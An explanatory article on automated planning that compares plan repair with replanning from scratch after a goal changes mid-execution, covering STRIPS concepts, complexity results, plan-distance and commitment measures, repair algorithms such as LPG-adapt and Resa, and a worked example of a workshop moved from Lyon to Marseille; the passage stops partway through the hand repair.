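# Plan repair versus replanning from scratch after a goal changes during execution

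## What does it mean for a goal to change while a plan is being carried out?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence concerned with working out, before acting, the steps that will achieve a goal. In the textbook problem the goal stays fixed, but people often change what they want once work is under way. The program doing the work (the *agent*) then has a partly completed plan for the old goal. It can edit that plan, which is *plan repair*, or make a new plan from the current situation without using the old one, which is *replanning*. Researchers have worked on both since the robot planners of the early 1970s. Several papers in 2026 returned to the question for agents built on large language models, the text-generating programs behind today's chatbots, because users now give these agents long tasks and interrupt them partway.

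### States, steps and plans

Much of the vocabulary comes from *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), which describes a problem solver for a robot. A *state* is a list of statements that hold at one moment, such as "the robot is at A" and "the box is at B." A *step* has a name, *preconditions* that must hold before the agent can take it, and *effects*. Pushing the box from B to C, for example, requires both the robot and the box to be at B. The effects are two lists that update the state. The *delete list* contains statements that the step makes false ("the box is at B"), and the *add list* contains statements that it makes true ("the box is at C").

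Nilsson and Fikes adopted the convention that whatever a step does not mention stays as it was. Without it, the program would have to prove after every move that each untouched object was still where it had been. Under this convention, when a message from the user changes an agent's goal, the message does not remove the results of completed steps, which stay in the world until a further step removes them.

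The statement that two boxes are next to each other follows from their positions, so it must be removed if one box moves. Nilsson and Fikes therefore stored every derived statement with the statements it was derived from. Goals need similar records. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a requirement may already have led an agent to intermediate conclusions and choices by the time the user withdraws it, and that these can keep influencing the agent afterwards.

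A *goal* is a condition that the final state must satisfy. A *plan* is a set of steps, fully or partly ordered, that leads from a starting state to a state satisfying the goal. A partly ordered plan fixes the order of two steps only where it matters. For example, an event organiser can hire a projector before or after printing badges, but must collect the guests' names before printing the badges. This dependency is a *causal link*, a record that one step produces a condition that a later step or the goal needs.

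Once execution starts, the plan splits into the *completed steps* and the *remaining plan*. *Deciding If, When, and Where to Replan for Robust Manipulation* (2026) describes a system for robots that handle objects. The system removes each action from the plan when the robot finishes it and inserts any corrective actions among the remaining ones, leaving unaffected actions unchanged. The robot may keep moving while the system computes a correction, so the correction has to fit the actions that remain when the computation finishes. An agent doing office work has the same problem if it keeps placing orders while it considers the user's latest message.

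### Goal changes and disruptions

A planning problem can be written as a pair ⟨*I*, *G*⟩, where *I* is the initial state and *G* is the goal. *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning* (Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati, 2014) describes an agent that has a plan for ⟨*I*, *G*⟩ but must now solve ⟨*I′*, *G′*⟩, where *I′* is the state of the world when execution stops and *G′* is the new goal. The new plan may also have to satisfy constraints left by the old one.

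A plan may need to change because of a disruption or a goal change, and both can happen at once. A *disruption* is an event in the world that makes a planned step impossible or useless while the goal stays the same. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) gives the examples of an airline cancelling a flight that the agent has booked and an outside software service starting to refuse the agent's requests. Here *G′* equals *G*, but *I′* differs from the state that the plan predicted. A *goal change* is a change in what the agent is asked to achieve. *G′* then differs from *G*, even though every step so far may have succeeded and *I′* may be exactly what the plan predicted. *Plan stability*, by Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), treats both as grounds for replacing a plan.

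A disruption and a goal change affect the remaining plan differently. In Tewari's model, a disruption breaks certain remaining steps, and the damage spreads along the causal links to every step that depended on them. The agent has a starting point, usually an error message, from which it can trace the damage forwards. After a goal change, every remaining step may still be executable, in which case an agent that ignores the change will finish the old plan without an error and deliver the wrong thing. To find the steps that no longer serve a purpose, the agent has to start at the goal and trace the causal links backwards.

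An agent has to be sure that the goal has changed, because users sometimes suggest changes and then drop them. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for four bags and then proposes two. The correct total falls from $300 to $150 if the user goes on to accept the proposal, but stays at $300 if the user rejects it. The paper calls the requirements that remain in effect the *active intent*. The goal changes only when the active intent changes, so a proposal doesn't count until the user settles on it, however much of the conversation it has taken up.

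### Four kinds of goal change

Zhang and colleagues represent what the user wants as a set of items, which the user changes by adding, deleting or replacing an item. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides interruptions to web-browsing agents in nearly the same way, into addition, retraction and revision. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) includes a fourth kind, a switch to another task. An example adapted from that paper can illustrate all four. A user has asked an agent to find a good restaurant in New York.

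In an *addition*, the user adds a requirement to the existing ones, for example by mentioning that they are vegan. Tack and colleagues classify this as a "reveal" and hold that the user's underlying intent has not changed, since the user was vegan all along and the agent has only now learned it. That describes the user fairly, but the agent now has more requirements to meet, and a steakhouse it had already shortlisted no longer qualifies.

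In a *revision*, one value replaces another, as when the location for a search changes from all of New York to Brooklyn. The agent has to delete the old value and add the new one in response to a single message. If it only adds the new value, it ends up with two locations.

A *retraction* removes a requirement, as when the vegan user decides that an ordinary menu will do. This kind of change affects the old plan least, because a plan that satisfied all the requirements also satisfies those that remain. At worst, the agent usually just spends effort or money on something nobody needs.

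In a *switch*, the task itself changes, as when the user stops asking for suggestions and wants a table booked, but the city and diet carry over. Tack and colleagues have their simulated users switch only after completing the current task. Switches in real work are often messier. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that leave a task unfinished, work on others in the same software project, and later return to it. The first task is only suspended, so an agent that discarded its partial work when it switched would lose something it needed later.

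These labels describe how the request changed, not how much of the finished work the change spoils. Zou and colleagues designed their interruptions so that none of them invalidates progress already made, but a small addition could still make an agent fail. In one case, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university on an online map and had already filled in a starting point when the user specified a different one, a place called Randyland. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times for the wrong journey. A few keystrokes would have fixed the mistake. The same kind of edit would cost much more to handle if it arrived after the agent had paid deposits.

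### What the agent can do next

The agent can *carry on* with the remaining plan unchanged. This is the right response to many retractions and sometimes to other changes. Tewari shows that when each revision carries a penalty, the best policy can be to keep executing a degraded plan that the agent would never choose if it were planning from scratch. The agent can *repair* the plan, keeping most of it and editing the parts that no longer fit. It can *replan* from the current state to the new goal, ignoring the old plan. It can *restart*, undoing what can be undone and then planning afresh. Or it can *abandon* the task, which for Tewari includes handing the problem to a human or breaking the goal down in some other way, as well as giving up.

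People easily confuse replanning with restarting, and some terms in the literature add to the confusion. In the category that Talamadupula and colleagues call "replanning as restart", the agent drops the old plan and the planner works without any constraints from it. The planner starts over, but the effects of the completed steps remain, and the new plan begins from that state.

Replanning and undoing earlier actions are separate choices. An agent can write a completely new plan and keep every earlier purchase, perhaps because the new plan has a use for them or because getting rid of them would cost more than it saved. It can also keep nearly all of the old plan and still cancel one booking. Even an agent that abandons the task has to decide whether to ask for refunds first. In the terms of the 1970 STRIPS note, undoing is a step with preconditions (the cancellation deadline has not passed)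 and effects (the booking is cancelled and some of the money is refunded). Like any other step, it belongs in a plan when it improves the plan.

Dropping a plan does not undo the commitments and expenses it has already created. In *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues imagine a traveller going from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas. A friend has arranged to meet the traveller at the airport there, and the traveller may have paid a non-refundable fare. If a cheaper flight appears, a planner that considers only the route and the new price will take it, even though the friend will be left waiting in Las Vegas and the first fare will be lost.

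### A workshop moves from Lyon to Marseille

In a hypothetical example, a user asks an agent to arrange a one-day workshop in Lyon for 20 people. The agent makes a ten-step plan and has completed six steps when the user writes again.

| Step | Status | What the step has left behind |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Collect names and diets | Completed | A list covering all 20 people |
| 2. Compare Lyon venues | Completed | Notes on venues in Lyon |
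| 3. Book a venue | Completed | A booking in Lyon and a 600 euro deposit, of which 450 euros is refundable |
| 4. Buy train tickets | Completed | 20 tickets to Lyon for 1,200 euros, half of it refundable |
| 5. Email invitations | Completed | 20 people who expect to go to Lyon |
| 6. Draft the agenda | Completed | A draft agenda |
| 7. Order catering | Remaining | |
| 8. Arrange a projector | Remaining | |
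| 9. Print badges | Remaining | |
| 10. Write the final schedule | Remaining | |

The new message moves the workshop to Marseille on the same date. This is a revision because it replaces one item in the goal, the city, and keeps the date, the number of people and the length of the event. The state of the world has not changed, so the agent still has a room in Lyon and 20 tickets to get there, and the guests still have invitations to Lyon.

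None of the four remaining steps is broken either. A caterer in Lyon will take the order and a hire firm there will deliver the projector, so an agent that carries on can complete all ten steps and still organise the workshop in the wrong city. An agent that repairs the plan keeps the general shape of the ten steps and works out which of them need a Marseille version. An agent that replans looks for the best way to hold a workshop in Marseille, given that it already has a guest list, a draft agenda, a room in Lyon and tickets to Lyon. An agent that restarts would first cancel the room and the tickets and withdraw the invitations. If it didn't check what was still useful, it would also throw away the guest list and then ask 20 people for their diets a second time.

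Before acting, the agent must decide which of the six completed steps still serve a workshop in Marseille, which to undo, and whether to edit the old plan or discard it and plan again from the current state. The second decision doesn't follow automatically from the first, because a useless train ticket may not be worth the trouble of returning.

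## What is gained by repairing a plan instead of replanning?

On many problems, repairing a plan takes less computation than making a new one because the agent has already done much of the planning, though this saving isn't guaranteed. Repair might also produce a plan that stays close to the old one, which matters if people or other agents have arranged their own work around the old plan. How much this stability is worth depends on who relies on the plan and what they rely on it for.

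### The cost of computing a repair

*Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) formalizes the claim about computation. An agent has a plan that solves ⟨*I*, *G*⟩ and needs one that solves ⟨*I′*, *G′*⟩, with the same steps available. The task is to decide whether a plan for the new problem can keep at least *k* steps of the old one, for a given *k*. Setting *k* as high as possible gives *conservative* modification.

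Nebel and Koehler judged difficulty by how fast the worst-case running time grows with the size of the problem. Computer scientists usually count a problem as easy if some algorithm solves it in *polynomial time*, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an *NP-complete* problem, an algorithm can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, but no known algorithm always finds one that quickly. STRIPS planning in general is *PSPACE-complete*, which most computer scientists believe is harder still.

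Repair can't be easier than planning in general, because planning from scratch is the special case of repair in which the old plan is empty and *k* is zero. This result is weak on its own, since an empty plan gives the agent nothing to reuse. Nebel and Koehler therefore also considered the case where the starting state is the same and the new goal differs from the old one by a single condition.

If planning for some kind of problem is hard, repairing a plan for it must sometimes be slow too, even when the goal gains only one condition. Otherwise, an algorithm could quickly plan for a goal with 30 conditions by starting with the empty plan, which achieves a goal with no conditions, and repairing it 30 times, adding one condition each time. Since that would make planning fast, at least one of the repairs must be slow in the worst case. This applies to every repair method, including methods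 that can throw away most of the old plan.

### Keeping as many steps as possible

Having to keep old steps can turn an easy problem into a hard one. Nebel and Koehler proved this by converting *satisfiability*, a logic puzzle that is the standard example of an NP-complete problem, into a repair problem. The puzzle is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause might be "*x* is true or *y* is false."

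The construction works like a game with tokens. For each of *m* variables, the agent starts with two tokens, one marked "true" and one marked "false." Under the old plan, the agent throws away all 2*m* tokens and then opens *m* + 1 locks. After the goal changes, the agent no longer has to discard the tokens. It must still open the locks, but it must also record a value for each variable and tick off each clause. It can record a value or tick off a clause only while every lock is open, and only by showing a matching token that it still holds.

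This problem is trivial for an agent that plans from scratch. The agent opens the locks without throwing anything away, so it holds both tokens for every variable and can mark every clause as satisfied.

Suppose the agent may delete at most *m* steps of the old plan. The old plan opens the locks at the end, so all the recording and ticking has to come after that. The agent must still have at least one token for each variable by then, so for each variable it has to delete at least one step that throws away a token. That uses up all *m* deletions and leaves exactly one token per variable. The agent can tick off every clause only if those tokens solve the puzzle. With 50 variables, it has more than a thousand trillion ways to choose which tokens to keep.

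Nebel and Koehler then adapted the construction so that the old and new goals differ by only one condition, and the problem stayed NP-complete. They also showed that, unless planning itself is easy, no fast general method can find the largest reusable part of a plan, so an agent can't rely on finding that part first and then planning the rest.

Their proof that repair can be strictly harder than planning depends on keeping the old steps in order. When they counted shared steps regardless of order, they found no case in which planning was easy and repair was hard. This matters because plan distance, the usual measure of stability, also ignores order.

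### When an old plan provably helps

These results concern the worst case over all problems of a given size, and an old plan that needs only minor changes may be far from the worst case. De Haan, Roubickova and Szeider (2013), in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse*, looked for conditions that guarantee fast reuse. They asked when repair is *fixed-parameter tractable*, meaning that an algorithm can solve it in time proportional to *f*(*k*) × *n*^*c*, where *n* is the size of the problem, *c* is a constant and *k* is a quantity expected to be small. The running time may rise steeply with *k*, but for any fixed *k* it grows only polynomially with *n*.

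In their basic version, the agent keeps the old plan whole. It adds steps before the plan to reach the plan's original starting state, and steps after it to get from the plan's final state to the new goal.

Repair can be slow even when the agent has to add only a few steps. An agent that adds five steps, each chosen from 1,000 options, faces 10^15 possible sequences. De Haan and colleagues proved that this problem is W[2]-complete, which is strong evidence that no algorithm can avoid this sort of growth.

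Repair becomes tractable when the agent can add only a few different steps, however often it uses each one. A step sets certain variables to fixed values, so the state after a series of added steps depends only on which steps the agent took and the order in which it last took each of them. Three available steps can therefore lead to at most 16 different states. Ten can lead to at most about ten million, which is manageable for a computer, and this limit doesn't grow with the rest of the problem. De Haan and colleagues suggest that repair after a failure could be tractable for this reason if limited resources leave the agent with few applicable steps.

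The guarantee no longer holds if the agent may also insert steps in the middle of the old plan. De Haan and colleagues proved this with an example in which the agent can add only steps that turn on a switch. The old plan contains steps that take effect only when the switch is on, but it turns the switch off before each of them. The agent chooses which of these steps take effect by choosing where to turn the switch back on, and the rest of the plan feeds the results through a logic circuit. Finding the right places for *k* insertions amounts to finding *k* inputs that make the circuit output "true."

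Moving the workshop from Lyon to Marseille has neither of the helpful features. The agent has to change steps throughout the plan, and booking each possible venue or train counts as a different step. The planning problem is still easy because the choice of caterer has almost no effect on the choice of train. The hardness proofs rely on choices that interact, so they are of little concern for an agent whose remaining tasks are mostly independent, whether it repairs or replans.

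### Measured running times

Repair saved a lot of time in early experiments. *Plan Modification versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1993) cites an average saving of 79% of the running time for PRIAR, a system that Kambhampati and Hendler tested on block-stacking puzzles. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because the puzzles were not worst cases. The baseline also favored repair, because PRIAR's planning from scratch became slow much sooner than its repair did as the puzzles grew.

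Nebel and Koehler tested a system called SPA, using old plans for stacking puzzles to solve a puzzle with eight blocks. When the old and new puzzles differed only in the number of blocks, repair never took longer than planning from scratch. When the blocks also started in different arrangements, the results were erratic, and repair sometimes took more than five times as long.

With another system, MRL, reusing a plan saved time on email-handling tasks but always added time on the stacking puzzles. The difference came almost entirely from *matching*, the work of deciding which object in the old problem corresponds to which object in the new one. Blocks are all alike, so there are many possible pairings. The email tasks have fewer, because a message would never be paired with a mailbox. An agent interrupted partway through its own plan mostly avoids this work, because it already knows that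 the 20 guests on its list are the same 20 guests as before. It also doesn't have to search a library for a suitable plan. Repair after a goal change therefore compares better with replanning than plan reuse did in MRL.

In 2006, Fox and colleagues built a repair method on an existing planner, LPG, and compared it with replanning. They reported that repair gave more stable plans and could find them more efficiently. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) likewise summarises the result as faster plans with fewer revisions after disruptions. However, *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) cites the same study for fewer revisions at an equivalent speed. The gain in stability is therefore better established than the gain in speed.

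The systems that save time use the old plan as a starting point for their search and drop any steps that get in the way. An agent should do the same if the only aim is to save computation. Nebel and Koehler concluded that keeping as many steps as possible makes sense only if skipping a planned step has a disadvantage.

### Plan distance

Fox and colleagues measured stability by *plan distance*, the number of steps that appear in one of two plans but not in the other. For an old plan π and a new plan π′,

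*d*(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|,

where the first term counts the old steps that the agent drops and the second counts the new steps that it adds. A distance of zero means that the two plans contain the same steps.

In the workshop example, four steps remained when the user chose Marseille: order catering in Lyon, hire a projector in Lyon, print badges and write the final schedule. If the agent repairs this plan, it books a Marseille venue, exchanges the train tickets, emails the guests, orders catering and a projector in Marseille, and keeps the steps for the badges and schedule. It could instead replan from scratch and find a Marseille hotel that provides the room, lunch, projector and badges in one booking. It would then only have to exchange the tickets, email the guests and write the schedule.

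| New plan | Old steps dropped | New steps added | Plan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited plan | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Fresh plan with the hotel | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The fresh plan keeps fewer of the old steps, but it is closer to the old plan by plan distance because it is shorter. Talamadupula and colleagues match each way of counting to a different need. Other agents that have relied on particular steps need to know which steps the agent dropped. A supervisor who wants an explanation of the new plan also needs to know which steps the agent added.

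Plan distance also ignores the order of steps. In their 2013 paper, Talamadupula and colleagues point out that a two-step plan has a distance of zero from the same plan in reverse, although the reversed plan may do something quite different or fail. If an agent switches to printing the badges before collecting the names, the plan has not changed by this measure. They suggest comparing causal links as well, which would show that the names no longer reach the printer.

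### Reasons for wanting stability

Fox and colleagues argued for stability partly because people watching a plan unfold have less to keep track of if it stays similar. They were also concerned that changes strain the system carrying out the plan. Another argument is that agents working together can predict one another more easily when their plans don't change much. Babli and colleagues note that the 2006 experiments didn't test this argument because they didn't include a community of agents.

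Repair also keeps more of a plan that has already been approved. Talamadupula and colleagues give the example of a planetary rover. Before it can adopt a new plan, mission controllers on Earth have to approve any changes, and the rover has to run mechanical and electrical checks. A plan that changes little gives the controllers less to review. The checks may also cover facts that are missing from the planner's model, so a new plan that is just as good according to the model could have a fault that the old plan didn't have.

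In 2005, William Cushing and Subbarao Kambhampati had already proposed a different basis for replanning. They argued that sensitivity to *commitments* distinguishes replanning from ordinary planning. According to the 2013 paper by Talamadupula and colleagues, including Cushing and Kambhampati, an agent acquires commitments when other agents base their plans on parts of its plan. Deadlines, cost limits and advance payments can also create commitments.

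A commitment of this kind doesn't usually bind the agent to particular steps. The traveller with a stopover in Las Vegas has promised to meet a friend, and any flight that arrives in time will do. The number of flights the traveller changes therefore doesn't determine whether the appointment is kept. For this reason, Talamadupula and colleagues represent a commitment as a condition that should come true, such as "the traveller meets the friend." They make it a *soft goal*, which the planner may leave unmet at a penalty. This is because the change that forced the agent to replan may have made some commitments impossible to keep.

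Most of the case for stability can be restated in terms of commitments. When a colleague has relied on one step of a plan, the agent should protect what the colleague needs from that step but can change the others. Talamadupula et al. also treat closeness to the old plan as a commitment, with a penalty for each old step that the new plan omits, so the restatement is partly true by definition. The effort of understanding or approving a revised plan grows with the number of changes, even if nobody was promised anything. Plan distance is a reasonable measure of that effort, but a much less obvious measure of harm to other agents.

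### Similarity and commitments in a warehouse

In 2014, Talamadupula and colleagues tested whether one measure can substitute for another. They used a simulated warehouse in which forklifts and transporters carry packages from shelves to packing stations. Packages sometimes fall off, and vehicles sometimes break down and need a tow to the garage. The 48 test problems each had one to 12 packages to pack.

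The same planner solved each problem in three versions. In the *restart* version, it searched for any plan that would work from the current state. In the *similarity* version, each step of the old plan became a soft goal, with a penalty for dropping it. In the *commitments* version, the soft goals were conditions between agents that the old plan would have brought about, such as a package reaching a packer or a tow truck towing a vehicle.

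Restart was orders of magnitude faster than either alternative, and the similarity version was especially slow, even on small problems. The similarity version produced the plans closest to the old ones, measured either by dropped steps alone or by full plan distance. But it generally broke the most commitments of the three, even though restart did not use the old plan at all.

Talamadupula and colleagues offer two explanations. A planner that minimises the number of changes may still change steps that other agents were relying on. A step that it keeps may also stop fulfilling a commitment because the world has changed. For example, the step "deliver the package to packer 2" is no use if packer 2 no longer has the package that should go with it.

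The experiment is less informative about speed because none of the three versions reused computation from the search for the old plan. Talamadupula and colleagues defend this by citing Nebel and Koehler, but a theorem about the worst case can't show that reuse would have saved no computation on these 48 problems. The running times show that searching from scratch for the plan with the fewest dropped steps is slow. Fox and colleagues' repair method instead starts with the old plan and adapts it.

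The count of broken commitments also treats them all as equally serious. A forklift that fails to hold a certain package counts as much as a package that never reaches its packer. The result is good evidence that a plan more similar to the original doesn't necessarily keep more commitments, but the count doesn't measure how much harm the broken commitments would do.

### Keeping the same resources

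Babli and colleagues proposed a measure between these two, called *plan commitment*. It compares the objects that two plans use, such as vehicles, drivers and places, because other agents are often waiting for a particular object. The agent doesn't need to know who has relied on what, so the measure is useful when agents communicate little.

This measure compares a new step with an old one by giving one point for each object they share, half a point for each object replaced by another of the same type, and one point if both steps are the same kind of action. The distance between the two steps is one minus the ratio of this total to the number of distinct objects and action names in them. Each new step is matched with the closest step in the old plan, and the distance of the whole plan is the average of the distances between these matches.

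Suppose the old plan has driver 0 load a package into truck 0 at a depot, and the new plan uses truck 2 instead. The package, driver and depot score one point each, the substitute truck scores half a point, and the shared loading action scores one, for a total of 4.5. There are six distinct items (the package, the driver, the depot, two trucks and the action), so the distance is 1 − 4.5/6 = 0.25.

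Babli and colleagues apply this to a delivery plan with five steps. If truck 0 becomes unavailable, the agent can replace only the truck or both the truck and the driver. Both appear in every step, so either change alters all five. Plan distance is 10 for each new plan, because five steps are dropped and five are added. Measured by plan commitment, the plan that replaces only the truck is closer to the original, at 0.270 against 0.457 for the plan that replaces both.

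In another of their examples, delivery agent A plans to drive a van to a city, and agent B plans to use the same van afterwards to take a package on to a village that trucks can't reach. A then loses its driver and discovers that the van is parked in a nearby village. Under both replanning and repair that minimises plan distance, A takes a closer truck instead. A finishes its delivery without trouble, but B finds no van waiting and loses 368 units of time.

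Repair based on plan commitment sends A's new driver to fetch the van. This lets B carry out its plan as intended, but the repair takes nine steps instead of five. It is also worse by plan distance, which is 14 instead of 10, and by A's own schedule, because A finishes about 88 time units later than it would with the truck.

Babli and colleagues also ran 60 trials with pairs of agents across delivery, rover and robot navigation tasks. Repair based on plan commitment caused fewer avoidable revisions to other agents' plans, and reduced the time lost when revisions were unavoidable. Each approach used a different planner, though, so part of the difference could come from the planners.

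### When the person who approved the plan changes the goal

The warehouse and delivery experiments changed the environment but kept the goals fixed. The case for plan stability is different when the person who approved the old plan no longer wants its result.

Any saving in computation still applies when the goal changes, since it doesn't depend on why the agent needs a new plan. The argument about observers applies only partly. A user who has just moved a workshop to Marseille expects the venue, the trains and the caterer to change, but would be surprised by a new date or a caterer who is still in Lyon. Plan distance counts replacing the caterer as two changes, one step dropped and one added, although the user has in effect asked for both. A fairer comparison would first make the requested changes to the old plan, then count how the new plan differs from the result.

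Plan commitment has a similar problem. It favours reusing the old plan's objects, which makes sense when the goal is the same and another agent may be waiting for the van. But after the move to Marseille, it would favour having the Lyon caterer drive lunch to Marseille over hiring a caterer nearby.

The agent has to consider separately what each earlier approval was for. The user agreed to spend 1,200 euros on tickets to Lyon, but might not agree to spend the same on tickets to Marseille. Their approval of the agenda probably still holds, because the agenda didn't depend on the city. Approval from somebody else may hold regardless of what the user now wants. If a finance department limited the total cost, changing the city doesn't remove that limit, and the agent has to count the money already spent on Lyon against it.

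The commitments to other people still matter most, because those people didn't ask for the change. The user can give up their own interest in a predictable plan, but not the guests'. Twenty people have kept the day free, and some may have arranged childcare around the times in the invitation. The event can no longer be in Lyon, but the agent can keep the date and try to keep the hours. That is a reason to prefer a Marseille venue that is free at the announced times over a slightly cheaper one that isn't, even if the user's message mentioned only the city.

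## How do plan-repair methods work?

A repair method must choose which remaining steps to keep and then fill the gaps. Researchers designed most of these methods for disruptions, and some suit a changed goal much better than others.

### Removing steps and then adding steps

In *Plan Repair as an Extension of Planning* (2005), van der Krogt and de Weerdt describe repair as removing steps that block the goal and adding steps that lead to it. In their example, someone about to drive to a meeting finds that the car has a flat tyre. The driver could add steps for changing the wheel and then drive as planned. If there is no time, the driver has to remove the car journey from the plan and add a taxi ride. O-Plan, an earlier system, could insert ready-made repairs such as a tyre change but never removed steps, so it couldn't recover from every failure.

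Adding steps is ordinary planning, and van der Krogt and de Weerdt left it to an existing planner called VHPOP. They contributed a way to choose which steps to remove. A plan with 20 steps has more than a million subsets of steps, so they considered only groups of steps on the edges of the plan. A step is on the edge if it depends on the starting state, if it achieves a goal, or if it has an effect that no other step uses.

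The method starts with groups of one step each. If no single group's removal leads to a solution, it extends every group inwards by one causal link and merges groups that overlap. It repeats this until it finds a solution or discards the whole plan, which amounts to replanning from scratch.

To compare the groups, the method removes each one from the plan and uses the planner's *heuristic*, a quick calculation for deciding where to search, to estimate the work needed to complete the rest. Many heuristics can't score a plan with missing steps, so the method treats each remaining fragment as a single artificial step with the preconditions and effects of the whole fragment. It then estimates the work of planning from scratch with these artificial steps available. The planner completes the most promising candidate by adding steps, without removing any more.

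The method replans from scratch as a last resort, so it can solve any problem that the underlying planner can, given enough time. It doesn't guarantee that the new plan is short or similar to the old one.

A changed goal needs no special treatment. The planner receives the new goal, and a step that served only the old one now has an unused effect, which makes it a candidate for removal. Van der Krogt and de Weerdt tested this on more than 250 problems in which either the starting state or the goals had changed. In one, a robot had to take a ball to room C instead of room A. Repair was faster than planning from scratch in all but a few cases. It did especially well on delivery problems that added new packages, because the planner could keep the whole old plan and plan only for the extra packages. But starting from an old plan can also lead to more backtracking. On one delivery problem, the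 planner backtracked 228 times when repairing and only 45 times when planning from scratch.

The repaired plans were slightly longer than fresh ones because the agent can end up achieving the old goal on its way to the new one. Suppose a plan takes a ball from room A to room B, and the user then wants it in room C. If the method keeps the three old steps, it has to add three more (pick up the ball in B, move to C and drop it). If it removes the old steps, it has to add four, because the robot must first go back to A. The method keeps the old steps because its estimate covers only the planning still to be done and ignores the effort of carrying out steps already in the plan. The robot therefore carries the ball to B and then to C, taking six steps where four would do.

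### Fixing one flaw at a time

Fox and colleagues built their repair method, LPG-adapt, on a planner called LPG. LPG uses *local search*, which improves a complete but faulty plan through small edits. It starts with an almost empty plan when planning from scratch, while LPG-adapt starts with the old plan.

The search first lists the plan's flaws. A flaw is a precondition or goal condition that nothing in the plan brings about, or a pair of steps that interfere with each other. LPG picks a flaw and generates the edits that could fix it. If a step lacks a precondition, for example, LPG can add another step that supplies it or remove the step that needs it. It scores each edit by the further flaws it is likely to cause, and LPG-adapt also penalises edits that make the plan less like the old one. The search usually makes the edit with the best score but sometimes chooses one at random, so that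 it doesn't keep returning to the same few plans. Once no flaws remain, it can stop or continue looking for a better plan.

LPG-adapt returns only plans without flaws, so its plans are valid in the planner's model. However, its search can miss the plan closest to the original, and it can't prove that a problem has no solution.

Goldman, Kuter and Freedman, in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning* (2020), list the old plan and the new goal *G′* among the inputs to this kind of repair. Each condition in *G′* that the old plan doesn't achieve becomes a flaw. LPG can't remove a goal condition, so it has to add a step. But a step that is no longer needed isn't a flaw, so the first valid plan the search finds may still contain it.

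Fox and colleagues' version assumed that execution hadn't started. Goldman and colleagues extended it to handle interruptions partway through by giving LPG the current state and only the remaining steps. When they tested it on disruptions, repair was clearly faster than replanning in a manufacturing domain called Openstacks. In a planetary rover domain, both took the same time, to the nearest hundredth of a second, on 18 of 20 problems. LPG solved these problems so quickly that repair could save almost no time.

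### Making the nearest plan the cheapest

*Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation* (Saetti and Scala, 2022) presents Resa, a method for finding the plan closest to the old one with a planner that has no repair features. Resa rewrites the planning problem so that each plan's cost equals its distance from the old plan. Any planner that looks for low-cost plans can then do the repair.

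| What the planner does | Cost |
|---|---|
| Uses a step from the old plan, up to the number of times it appeared there | 0 |
| Uses such a step more often than the old plan did | 1 |
| Uses a step that was not in the old plan | 1 |
| Gives up a step from the old plan | 1 |

The last row needs a workaround because a plan's cost normally includes only the steps taken, not those left out. Resa gives every old step a marker and changes the goal to require that all the markers be on. Using an old step turns its marker on at no extra cost. Once the planner has finished the real plan, it takes an artificial step called "switch," after which it can take no more real steps. It can then turn on the remaining markers only by taking dummy steps, each of which adds 1 to the plan's cost.

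The dummy steps add |π \ π′|, the number of old steps dropped, to the total. New and repeated steps add |π′ \ π|. This total is the plan distance, so the plan with the lowest total is also the nearest to the old plan. The rewritten problem grows only in proportion to the size of the original problem and the old plan.

Resa is guaranteed to return the nearest plan when it uses an *optimal* planner, which always returns a lowest-cost solution. *Satisficing* planners give up that guarantee to solve larger problems, and with them Resa may return a plan that is far from the nearest. To handle a goal change, the agent replaces the old goal in the problem with the new one. The proof still applies, since it doesn't require the old plan to have achieved the goal.

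Saetti and Scala tested Resa on 666 problems based on the 2018 International Planning Competition. They changed each problem's starting state by carrying out one, two or five random actions, but kept the goals the same. Each planner had 30 minutes per problem.

| Planner | Type | Problems | Solved by replanning | Solved with Resa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A\* without a heuristic | Optimal | 318 | 118 | 189 |
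| A\* with a simple heuristic | Optimal | 318 | 125 | 234 |
| Delfi1 | Optimal | 318 | 243 | 229 |
| Lama | Satisficing | 348 | 247 | 263 |
| BFWS | Satisficing | 348 | 173 | 175 |

A\*, a standard search algorithm, gained the most because it explores the free steps first, which are those of the old plan. Delfi1, which won the competition's contest for optimal planners, solved slightly fewer problems with Resa. With Resa, it searched fewer possibilities but spent a lot of time preparing the rewritten problems. Resa's advantage also shrank as the situation moved further from the one the old plan was made for. With the simple heuristic, A\* and Resa solved 85 of the 106 problems altered by one random action and 72 of the 106 altered by five.

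On the problems that both approaches solved, Resa with an optimal planner produced plans much closer to the old ones. In Nurikabe, a puzzle domain, Delfi1's average distance from the old plan fell from 14.9 to 3.7. But in Termes, where a robot builds towers out of blocks, the average distance with Lama rose from 605 to 1,160. The old plans in Termes were very long, and Saetti and Scala think these plans gave the search no useful guidance.

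They also compared Resa with LPG-adapt, which could handle only three of the seven domains. In a farming domain, Resa with Delfi1 had an average distance of 14.5, against 126.5 for LPG-adapt, and each solved about 15 problems. In Termes, LPG-adapt solved all 54 problems and Delfi1 solved 35, and both averaged at most one change from the old plan. Local search is therefore still useful when the old plan is long and needs few changes.

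### Repairing the workshop plan by hand

The workshop plan has four steps left, which cover catering in Lyon, a projector in Lyon, the badges and the schedule. After the move to Marseille, the new goal has seven conditions. There must be a room in Marseille, the guests must have tickets to Marseille and know where to go, lunch and a projector must be in the room, and the badges and schedule must be ready.

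The agent can trace each condition back to the steps that support it:

1. **Badges.** Printing them requires the list of names, which the agent already has. This step stays as it is.
2. **Schedule.** Writing it requires the draft agenda, which exists, and the address of the room. The address used to come from the Lyon booking and must now come from a booking in Marseille. The step stays, but one of its causal links changes.
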